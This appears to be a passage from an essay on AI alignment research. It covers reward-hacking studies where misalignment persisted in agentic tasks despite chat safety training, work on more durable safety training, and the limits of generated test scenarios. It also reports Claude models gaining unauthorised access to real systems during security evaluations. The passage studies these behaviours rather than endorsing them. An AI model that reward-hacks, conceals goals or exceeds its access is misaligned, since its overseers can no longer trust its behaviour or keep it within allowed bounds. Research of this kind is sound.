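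Later work found a similar gap without a planted trigger. In reward hacking experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, safety training on ordinary chats made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but misalignment persisted on tasks where it acted as an agent (abstract quoted by thezvi in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*). The safety training may have covered only one kind of situation, as it did when Anthropic's earlier safety environments lacked tools, so the result doesn't require the model to have concealed a goal. A developer who tested only in chats would see the same good score whether the model was concealing a goal or the training was too narrow.

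More varied safety training reduced this misalignment, and some improvements lasted through later training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on generated documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems, and the benefit remained after reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that hostile prompts affected their model less than the comparison model, while prompts asking for helpful health advice worked equally well on both. Their model also resisted later training on bad medical advice better than a model that had received no reinforcement learning, but this difference could come from the beneficial scenarios or from reinforcement learning in general. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs would last through extensive further training.

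### Failures that nobody thinks to test

A generator can test only what a person or model thinks to ask for. Anthropic found in 2025 that models were good at varying a seed but poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so Petri relied on people for scenario ideas. Rainbow Teaming has a similar limit, because its grid shows which cells are empty but can't show that a whole category was left out.

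Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in four separate incidents during security evaluations. Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. According to its September 2026 assessment, the company had never tested the models on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since added such exercises, which will help with similar failures but not with unfamiliar ones.

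One reply is that good training may generalise to failures nobody has identified. Biased reasoning had declined across Anthropic's models before the company began to track it closely, and in two recent models it also fell or stayed low during reinforcement learning. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to better environments and more alignment training, but it changed too many things between models to be sure. Another reply, which Chen and colleagues propose as future work, is to train a model to forecast the failures of the next generation of models from those of earlier ones.

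*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research may produce convincing results that contain systematic errors neither people nor AI agents notice. The risk is greatest where success is hard to judge. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by choosing failures that already had benchmarks, so their results may not extend to failures without benchmarks.
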